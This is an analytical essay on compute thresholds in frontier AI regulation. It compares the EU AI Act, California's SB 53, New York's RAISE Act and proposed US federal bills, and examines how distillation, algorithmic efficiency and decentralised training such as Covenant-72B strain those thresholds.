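The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a compute threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. According to the Commission's FAQ, this is the typical compute for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the usual formula for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens), such a model reaches the threshold after about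 17 trillion tokens.

The compute threshold is only a guide. The rules may exclude a model above it that isn't general enough, and may still cover a model below it. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but it will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains.

The provider of a general-purpose model must document how it made the model, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

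The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before a large training run starts. Under Article 55, the provider must also assess and reduce the risks, including by testing the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. Enforcement began in August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

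The Commission can make exceptions to the 10^25 line in both directions. A provider can present evidence that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. Safeguards generally don't count as evidence, because the model itself still poses the risk they reduce. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must move the line when technological change makes this necessary, and can do so without new legislation.

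Providers must count the compute used for reinforcement learning and other further training as well as the first training run, because the Commission treats everything a provider later does to a model as part of the same model. If a provider trains on text generated by another model, it must also count the compute used to generate that text, unless the text is publicly accessible. It doesn't have to count the compute used to train the other model.

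Distillation therefore appears to take very little compute. If a stronger model writes 100 billion tokens of training text and uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, that takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the 10^25 threshold. The smaller model may gain a lot of ability from this text while its compute total barely changes.

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission counts a change as significant if it uses a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model like Kimi K2.5, trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, that threshold would be about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. If this were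 the case for a model like Kimi K2.5, its threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, almost 60 times lower. The Commission thinks few modifications meet the one-third threshold today, but expects the number to grow.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As in Europe, the total includes operations used in further training.

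All developers of such models must publish basic information about each new one, such as its intended uses and any restrictions. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

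The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

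New York's RAISE Act is now very similar, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it, and signed the changes in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version defines a frontier model by the 10^26 operations alone. For the heavier duties, it replaced a compute-based test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

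A company with huge investments but few customers could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and avoid the heavier duties in both states. Most leading developers have revenue far above $500 million, so this matters mainly for newcomers.

New York is stricter than California in some ways. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a statement with the state naming their main owners and three contacts, and renew it every two years. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act exempts New York universities when they do academic research.

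Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the states' most ambitious bills failed, while modest ones that resemble companies' existing practices became law.

### Federal rules and bills

Federal policy used the 10^26 figure before either state did. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also required reports on any computing cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations a second, the speed of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal statute has replaced it.

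Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft law in June 2026 that would have blocked some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Unlike the state laws, the draft had a revenue test even for the basic category of "frontier developer", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

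In July, the two replaced this draft with the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of developers. The lowest level is based on compute alone, while developers in the upper two must also meet tests of revenue and AI spending over the past three years. The table compares these levels with the state laws.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | Main duties |
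|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Publish basic information, report safety incidents |
| SB 53 and RAISE | The same, with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each model, report safety incidents |
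| FRONTIER Act (July) | The same, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, pay for a yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Give an independent organisation continuous access to check the company's safety measures |

The spending test would cover some well-funded newcomers that the state revenue tests miss. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte argued that it would also let smaller companies build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

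The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model for up to 90 days at a time. The Secretary would first have to find in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply to any developer with a model above 10^26 operations, even if the developer had no revenue.

In October, Politico published a leaked draft of another federal bill, which Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Its threshold for frontier models is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) instead criticises the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both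 could be right, since a low threshold can bring many companies under rules that require little of them.

Congress now has three main AI bills to consider, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline of the draft.

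The July version of the FRONTIER Act used a compute threshold. We can't tell from Hashim and colleagues' comparison whether the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act has one, because it focuses on what would happen to a covered model and doesn't give the definitions that determine which models are covered.

The SAFE AI Act could lead the government to restrict compute, as well as use it to decide which companies to watch. The Act would let a government centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" they use to develop them. Training compute is the most obvious input.

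### Why legislators chose compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best single measure available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, because it combines several useful properties.

One reason to use compute is that a company can estimate it before training a large model, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. Regulators can't test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, or count its users until people are using it. Compute also roughly tracks ability, as the scaling laws show, so regulators can use it to choose which models to examine before they know exactly what the models can do.

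Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold mostly spares universities and small companies. Outsiders can also check a developer's figure, at least roughly. The Commission lets providers estimate compute from the design of the model, as the 6 × N × D formula does, or from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × training time

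An H100 performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at 16-bit precision. If it averages 40% of that speed over a 90-day run, it completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The table shows how many H100s would be needed to reach each threshold in such a run. The costs assume the same price per FLOP as Covenant-72B, whose 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP would have cost about $1.6 million in rented chips. Training in an efficient data centre would probably cost less.

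| Threshold | H100s needed for 90 days | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | $330,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | $33 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $330 million |

The argument from cost is convincing at 10^26, because only a rich company or a government could afford a training run of that size. The 10^25 threshold also covers well-funded startups, so Sacks's objection has some force there. The 10^23 threshold is meant to separate general-purpose models from small or specialised ones. It doesn't single out large firms, since a university department might be able to afford that much compute.

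Heim and Koessler propose compute as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. In their proposal, a model above the threshold would get more scrutiny, such as tests and a risk assessment, and the precautions it needs would depend on the results. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology and the market change.

The laws mostly follow this advice. None of them bans a model just because it took a lot of compute. Crossing the EU's threshold leads to a risk assessment, and crossing California's mainly means having to publish information. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would require a separate finding of danger.

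California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of terms such as "frontier model". The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are close to Heim and Koessler's. But only the legislature can change the law, so California will probably react more slowly than the European Commission could. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out the law to matter for AI policy elsewhere in the US and abroad.

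### Ability follows training compute

All these thresholds are based on the assumption that a model trained with more compute is usually more capable. The regression by Mertens and colleagues supports this assumption at the frontier, but distillation and better training data make it less reliable for models further behind.

California's law relies on this assumption the most. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how well the model performs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that GPT-5 was trained with about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put one of the best models of 2025 below California's threshold. New York's law and the lowest level of the FRONTIER Act use the same definition.

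The EU relies less on this assumption, because providers can challenge the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. But someone still has to notice a capable model that no one had to report. The Commission can test an open-weight model as soon as it appears, but a small model that a company uses only internally would be much harder to discover.

None of the thresholds count the compute a model uses to answer questions, although reasoning models can now give better answers by using more of it.

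### Dangerous abilities appear first in the largest runs

Under a law that covers only the largest models, regulators will notice a new danger in time if it appears in those models first. California's legislature stated this assumption openly. It wrote in its findings that its law should warn the public about risks from "the very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. It added that models developed by smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

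Pilz and colleagues also expect the largest developers to reach new capabilities first. This makes the early warning useful, but it doesn't deal with the developers who follow. If the first developer finds that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can add safeguards. A smaller developer may reach the same ability two years later with a model that is still below the compute threshold.

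The EU's power to designate models only partly solves this, because designation depends in part on how a model compares with the most advanced ones. A model that can help with a serious attack is still dangerous after newer models have far surpassed it. But the Commission couldn't then easily claim that its capabilities match those of the leading models, and would have to argue instead that its impact matches theirs.

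Biden's executive order allowed for one exception to the assumption. Its threshold for models trained on biological data was a thousand times lower than its general threshold, because a specialised model might be dangerous at a much smaller size. The EU and the two states have no similar threshold for specialised models.

### Large runs need large, visible sites

Developers report their own compute, so a government that doubts a figure needs a way to check it. This is easier if a large training run needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity, because electricity companies, chip makers and cloud providers would all know something about the run.

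The cluster rule in the 2023 order depended on this assumption. It applied only to chips in one data centre, so a company could have stayed below the threshold by dividing the same chips between two sites. The current EU and state rules count the whole training run wherever it takes place, so spreading it out doesn't change a developer's duties, though it does make a false report harder to detect.

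The size of the site also depends on the threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP with 32,000 chips would be hard to hide from the chips' suppliers. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200, which a large cloud company could rent out without anyone else noticing. At 10^23 FLOP, the chips would fit in four ordinary eight-chip servers, so regulators would have to rely on the developer's word or examine the finished model.

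### Each model has one identifiable provider

The laws assume that each model has a company behind it, because someone has to write the safety framework, report incidents and pay any fines. This is true of most models, including open-weight ones such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Releasing a model's weights counts as deploying it in California, and can count as putting it on the market in the EU even if the download is free.

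The provider is harder to identify when many people train a model together. Covenant-72B, for example, is above the EU's guideline for a general-purpose model. Covenant AI organised the training and released the model under its own name, so it would probably be the provider if the Act applied. If a network published a model anonymously, the Commission would have no clear company to contact.

California defines a frontier developer as a person who used, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed 10^26 operations. If 20 independent groups each contributed a twentieth of a run slightly above that threshold, none of them would have passed it alone. New York's law could cover such a run because its definition of a "person" includes a group of people acting together, while California's list of definitions doesn't define the word. But New York would still have to show that strangers who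 joined an open network were acting together, and then decide which of them should have filed the reports.

The one-third rule for modifications assumes instead that responsibility passes from one provider to another at some point. This works when a single company makes a large change. But if 50 developers each make a small change to the same model in turn, the final version could be very different even though none of them used a third of the original compute.

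### The number of providers stays small

Regulators can read every safety framework and discuss every risk assessment if there are ten developers, but they would struggle if there were a thousand. The EU's system takes a lot of work for each model because the Commission has to consider every provider's evidence that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies each year, even if the frontier stays concentrated. If the compute of the largest runs grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years). After that time, a threshold set at the level of the largest runs would also cover developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute, if their compute grows equally fast. After another 17 months, it would cover developers with a hundredth.

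The revenue and spending tests limit this growth, because a small company doesn't take on the heaviest duties just by training a bigger model. They also make the heaviest duties depend most on the industry staying concentrated. New York divides the cost of running its programme among large developers. If many organisations with less than $500 million in revenue produced the powerful models instead, fewer companies would be left to pay for monitoring a larger number of models.

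The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, which would keep small companies exempt as computing gets cheaper. But its summary doesn't mention a power to lower them, so Congress would probably have to pass another law to cover a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous.

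## What would compute thresholds get wrong?

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model or put heavy duties on a model that doesn't need them. Some causes of these errors matter only if AI development spreads to many independent groups, but others already matter while a few firms dominate the industry.

### Abilities sink below the line

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year, while a fixed threshold stays where it is. If compute efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, the rate in the $1,000 calculation, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^24 in about 2.2 years:

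years = ln(10) ÷ ln(2.8) ≈ 2.2

We can use the same formula to calculate how much warning a threshold gives. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a very large training run. The table gives the number of years until developers can reach that ability with 10^25 FLOP. After that, the EU no longer presumes that their models pose systemic risk.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ability first appears at 10^26 FLOP | Ability first appears at 10^27 FLOP |
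|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment) | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 2.8-fold (the $1,000 calculation) | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Sometimes the warning is even shorter. Less than six months after GPT-5 came out, Kimi K2.5 nearly matched it with training compute of little more than half the EU's threshold. Developers who are catching up can learn from stronger models as well as use better algorithms, which may explain why this took months rather than years.

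In April 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued against thresholds because of this problem, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American banking law puts extra duties on banks above a certain size, and banks generally want to grow. But compute is a cost, so AI companies try to use less of it for the same result whatever the law requires. Ball concludes that legislators have two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold to match the largest training runs, it covers only a few big firms, and smaller ones soon reach the same abilities below it. If they leave it unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry.

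Ball's later Hyperdimensional post, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, gives the example of models with 8 billion parameters that matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks eighteen months after its release. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25, about 29 times as much. The real efficiency gain was probably smaller, because small models tend to do worse at things these benchmarks don't test, such as obscure facts and long tasks.

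Ball also expects thresholds to give developers another reason to use less compute. The same prediction appears in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the research arm of Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses. Neither names a developer that has limited its compute for this reason. The incentive should be strongest for a company just below the threshold, and weak for a leading developer that expects to earn billions from a better model.

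The main reply, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, appeared in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. It defends thresholds as a way to look for dangers that no model poses yet. If new abilities usually appear first in the largest training runs, as Pilz and colleagues also expect, regulators can require tests of those models and exempt the rest. If the tests find nothing dangerous, regulators can raise the threshold. Testing every new model instead would mean thousands of expensive evaluations, which large companies can afford much more easily than startups.

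This argument defends compute thresholds only as an early warning. *Transformer* acknowledges that they might eventually have to be lowered to cover smaller models that reach the same ability later, but leaves that question open.

### The count leaves out some sources of ability

A model can gain ability from compute that nobody counts as part of its training. Much of the criticism on this point predates the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which settle part of it. The table shows what a provider must count towards the 10^25 threshold.

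| Source of ability | Does its compute count? |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and other further training | Yes |
| Private text written by a model, including text the provider throws away | Yes |
| Weights taken from existing models | Yes |
| Publicly accessible text written by a model | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
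| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Reasoning while people use the finished model | No |

The rule about discarded text matters for reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and learns from some of them. In the INTELLECT-2 project, the machines generating these attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. If the attempts count as model-written text, which seems the natural reading, the total compute is five times that of the updates alone.

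The rule about existing weights can have the opposite effect. Ball describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI used very little compute to merge open models into one that scored better than any of them. Under the guidelines, a provider that merges two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each has to report 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold even if the merged model is hardly better than either original.

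Distillation is the biggest gap, because it adds so little to a model's compute count. The teacher model's training doesn't count even if the same company made both models, so a company could release a student model that falls well below the threshold but got much of its ability from a training run far above it.

The Commission makes this exclusion because a developer that distils another company's model usually can't find out how much compute went into it. If the teacher's compute counted, even a tiny, weak model distilled from a huge one would face the heaviest duties.

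The other large gap is the compute that models use to reason when they answer. Caputo argued in early 2025 that the EU would have to stretch the phrase "cumulative compute" quite far to capture what makes reasoning models capable. The EU's guidelines now count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the extra compute it uses for each answer. *Transformer* suggests that a law could count this compute too, or could cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, an option it calls "a bit of a fudge".

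Caputo also suggested that the era of improving models through ever-larger first-stage training runs might be ending, and that many more companies would then reach the frontier. So far the largest runs have kept growing, and few companies are at the frontier still. Caputo's more practical warning was that the 10^25 figure may matter much more than a legal "presumption" normally would, and this has held up better. The Commission can designate a capable model below the line, but it has limited staff and needs some way to decide where to look.

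Cohere objects more broadly that capability isn't the same as risk. A model that searches a historical archive and a similar one that summarises patients' notes may have used the same compute, but a mistake by the second could injure someone. This is a strong argument against using compute alone, but none of the laws do that. The EU has separate rules for risky uses of AI, and *Transformer* agrees that thresholds don't help with problems such as racial bias or fake sexual images.

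Even the compute that does count can be hard to add up. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open research project's training run for a model that has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token. The plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold, while counting all of them gives 5.8 × 10^25, nearly six times the threshold. The first figure is right because the law counts operations the computers actually perform, but the Commission's guidelines give the simple formula only for models that use all their parameters.

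Outsiders often have even less information. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold, while Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10^27, which is some 60 times higher and far above the threshold. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Commission asks providers to estimate their compute to within 30%, but it would have to demand their internal records to check.

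### Who is responsible for Covenant-72B?

Covenant-72B is the best test so far of whether a jointly trained model has an identifiable provider, since anyone with suitable chips could join its training run.

Training Covenant AI's model took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly five times the EU's guideline for a general-purpose model. The model also writes text and was trained on a broad collection of web pages, much like the Commission's example of a model the rules cover. Covenant AI could argue that its model isn't general enough, but that would be hard because its researchers tested it on subjects ranging from school science to general knowledge.

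According to the Commission, when a group has a model developed by different people or organisations and releases it, the provider is usually the group's coordinator, but sometimes may be the group itself. Covenant AI fits the description of a coordinator well. It designed the model, prepared the training text, changed the schedule during the run and released the weights under its own name. In *Checkpoint-One*, it called the project "our first large-scale 72B LLM training run".

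The others involved are much less likely to be providers. The contributors supplied computing power and updates but didn't publish the model. Hugging Face hosts the files, but the guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model as the provider, not the site that hosts it. The Block reported that Covenant AI's founder accused Bittensor's co-founder of keeping authority over the network, but even if that is true, controlling the payments isn't the same as releasing a model.

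The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A free download can count if it is part of a commercial activity, which is likely for Covenant AI because its contributors earned a tradable currency.

The remaining duties are light. Lidin and colleagues released the model under an Apache licence, which lets people use, change and share it freely. Providers of such models don't have to write the usual technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU if they don't charge for access and the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission's examples of charging all involve users who pay or see advertisements, so paying contributors in TAO probably doesn't remove the exemption. Covenant AI would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. It could write the summary fairly easily, because it chose the data and assigned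 each contributor a share.

The systemic-risk threshold is about 21 times Covenant-72B's compute, and the 10^26 threshold in California and New York is about 210 times. The table shows how soon a similar run would cross each threshold.

| Yearly growth of decentralised runs | Years to reach 10^25 FLOP | Years to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold (the trend before Covenant-72B) | 1.0 | 1.8 |
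| 5-fold (the growth of frontier runs) | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 2-fold | 4.4 | 7.7 |

Decentralised training runs haven't kept up 20-fold growth since Covenant-72B. Even the trillion-parameter run that BlockEden.xyz described in April would have stayed below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would have taken only 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP if it had used all its parameters for every token and trained on as much text as Covenant-72B.

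Some of the duties that apply above 10^25 FLOP would work for a run like this. Covenant AI set the size of the model and the amount of text in advance, so it could have estimated the compute and notified the Commission before training started. When fewer people joined than expected, the run took longer but kept the same target.

Other duties would be much harder to meet. A provider of a model with systemic risk has to protect it against theft, but every Covenant contributor needed a full copy of the weights to take part. The company also published a version before training had finished. If a risk assessment later found something dangerous, it would be too late to keep the model private, because dozens of strangers could already have copies.

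A coordinator can also disappear. If Covenant AI closed, people could keep using the weights, but nobody would be left to update the documents or report an incident. The same could happen with an open-weight model from any small company, but it is more likely with a temporary alliance of people who have never met.

The network's next model shows how quickly responsibility can become unclear. Dendrite Holdings published Teutonic-I after a contest in which people took turns improving the current best version. It chose the 191st winner, so up to 191 rounds of training by different contestants went into the model. The company is probably the provider because it released the model. But contestants could use any data, so the company may be unable to write an accurate summary of the training data.

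Nobody has published the contest's total compute either. A model of this size passes 10^23 FLOP after training on somewhat less than 2 trillion tokens, and the contest's many rounds together could have used more or fewer.

### Regulators lose sight of scattered runs

Kryś and colleagues expect large training runs to become harder for regulators to find as training needs less communication between sites. If a run is split between cloud companies, each company that checks its own customers sees only its part of the run, unless the companies share information. Ball sees the same problem in proposals to make data centres identify customers who rent a lot of compute.

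Stopping a run could become harder too. In a true peer-to-peer network, participants would coordinate directly and replace any machine that dropped out. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network might leave governments no obvious point at which to intervene. Governments can still oversee the large clusters that run open-weight models for many users, but a peer-to-peer network could take over that work too.

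Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think the danger from decentralised training is exaggerated for now. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they cite research suggesting that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even when all of a company's sites are counted. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know who rents their largest clusters. Connecting many sites would also take a lot of construction, which is hard to hide.

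The other *Transformer* article adds that a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie about it to the government, with a good chance of getting caught.

These replies are convincing at 10^26 FLOP but weaker at 10^25, where a run costs about a tenth as much and many more organisations could afford one. Reinforcement learning could weaken the replies further, because the machines don't need to exchange data as often and need less of the special construction that Heim and Pilz expect governments to notice. Epoch AI's Ege Erdil cautions in the same article that researchers don't yet understand reinforcement learning well.

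Openly decentralised training runs have been some of the easiest to see. A group that needs strangers' chips has to advertise for them. Covenant AI coordinated its run through a public blockchain, and anyone could follow the Marin run live. A government worried about secret training should probably worry more about private companies and other governments that spread their own chips over many sites.

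A government could also have stopped the Covenant run through its validator, its storage company or its payment system. Kryś and colleagues warn about a system that developers are still trying to build, and their warning will become more urgent if large runs begin to work without a coordinator.

### A fixed line fails under concentration too

Even if the same firms keep making the best models, more and more models will pass a fixed threshold as those firms' compute grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

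They first estimated how fast the total compute available for AI would grow. One analysis put this growth at 3.4-fold a year, while training compute in Epoch AI's database had grown 6.3-fold a year. They gave the first figure three times as much weight as the second, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of the total compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

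Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, developers used roughly ten times as much compute in total on each tenfold larger class of model. Since each model in the larger class also takes about ten times as much compute, each class has about the same number of models.

This explains why the count grows faster and faster. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. If every class below that has a similar number, then roughly:

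new models above the line each year ≈ 15 × log10(largest run ÷ line)

When the largest training run is ten times the threshold, about 15 new models cross it in a year. That rises to about 30 when the largest run is 100 times the threshold and about 45 when it is 1,000 times, even if the number of firms at the frontier stays the same.

The latest detailed count, from mid-2025, is Epoch AI's list of 33 public models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that probably didn't but might have. Epoch estimated many of the compute figures from benchmark scores or a company's known resources. The list excludes models released since, so the true number in December 2026 must be higher, but we can't yet tell whether it is on course to reach 165.

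In a separate projection, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the number grows at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it will be a little over 100 at the end of 2028, well within Kumar and Manning's forecast range.

The number of models subject to the EU's extra duties will differ from Kumar and Manning's estimate. Some developers release their models only outside the EU, and when Kumar and Manning wrote, it was unclear whether image and video models would count. But their data mostly cover well-known models, so they probably miss many that are far below the frontier. Companies that heavily modify a model could also add to the total.

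The problem looks smaller when counted in companies instead of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If those 12 companies made all 165 models in the median forecast, they would average about 14 each. A company can use the same copyright policy for all its models, but it has to document each one and keep assessing its risks while it is in use.

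Many of these models will be far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, released in February 2025. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since then, they now use close to 10^28 FLOP, and the EU's threshold is around a thousandth of that.

The Commission can exempt models that aren't among the most advanced, and it treats "most advanced" as a level that rises over time. But it has to decide each case separately, give reasons for its decision, and let the provider respond before it refuses an exemption. A hundred such cases would keep its staff busy with models that are probably harmless.

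### Should the line go up or down?

Defenders of thresholds reply that governments can move them, as the Commission has already done with its guideline for general-purpose models. It first proposed 10^22 FLOP in April 2025, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and had raised this to 10^23 by July. The Commission explained that the smaller models it had used as examples were academic and non-profit research projects, which it didn't think the rules should cover.

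The 10^25 threshold is harder to adjust because there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. In 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons, for *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier abilities with less compute. He said the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add direct measures of ability.

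A compute threshold that tracks the frontier has to rise fivefold a year, while one that tracks a particular dangerous ability has to fall by a factor of 2.8 a year if algorithms improve at that rate. The table starts both at 10^26 FLOP.

| Years later | Line that follows the frontier | Line that follows one ability | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 14 |
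| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 196 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 2,744 |

No single compute threshold can for long both cover a manageable number of models and keep covering models with a given level of ability, however often regulators update it. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year at the median, which a regulator could manage. But within a year it would stop covering new models that had only just reached the previous year's abilities.

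A threshold that keeps falling has a different problem, because at around 10^23 FLOP compute doesn't separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and thousands of small developers could have to report theirs. The Commission's examples near that level include a language model with only 600 million parameters, which is above the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, and another with 3.8 billion parameters, which is below it.

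Ball and the defenders of thresholds disagree less than their titles suggest. Ball accepts that thresholds are a reasonable way to identify the models the largest companies will train over the next couple of years, and *Transformer* supports using them for roughly that purpose. They disagree mainly about what to do next. Ball doubts that covering only the largest firms adds much safety, since they already test their models. But a company rushing to beat a rival can shorten voluntary tests, and a legal duty makes that harder. The evidence favours keeping a high threshold to catch new dangers when they first appear, and finding another approach for the models that follow.

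### Which errors depend on decentralisation?

Of these problems, only the lack of an identifiable provider depends mainly on whether AI becomes decentralised. When one company trains and releases a model, the Commission knows whom to contact. The problem would become serious if a network without a coordinator trained a model well above 10^25 FLOP. The largest decentralised run so far was far below that level and had a company in charge.

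Compute thresholds are harder to enforce when the chips are scattered, whether AI stays concentrated or becomes decentralised. If the largest firms split their training runs between sites, regulators will find it harder to verify the compute they report, though they still know who owns the chips. If thousands of independent people supply the chips, regulators may also struggle to stop a run.

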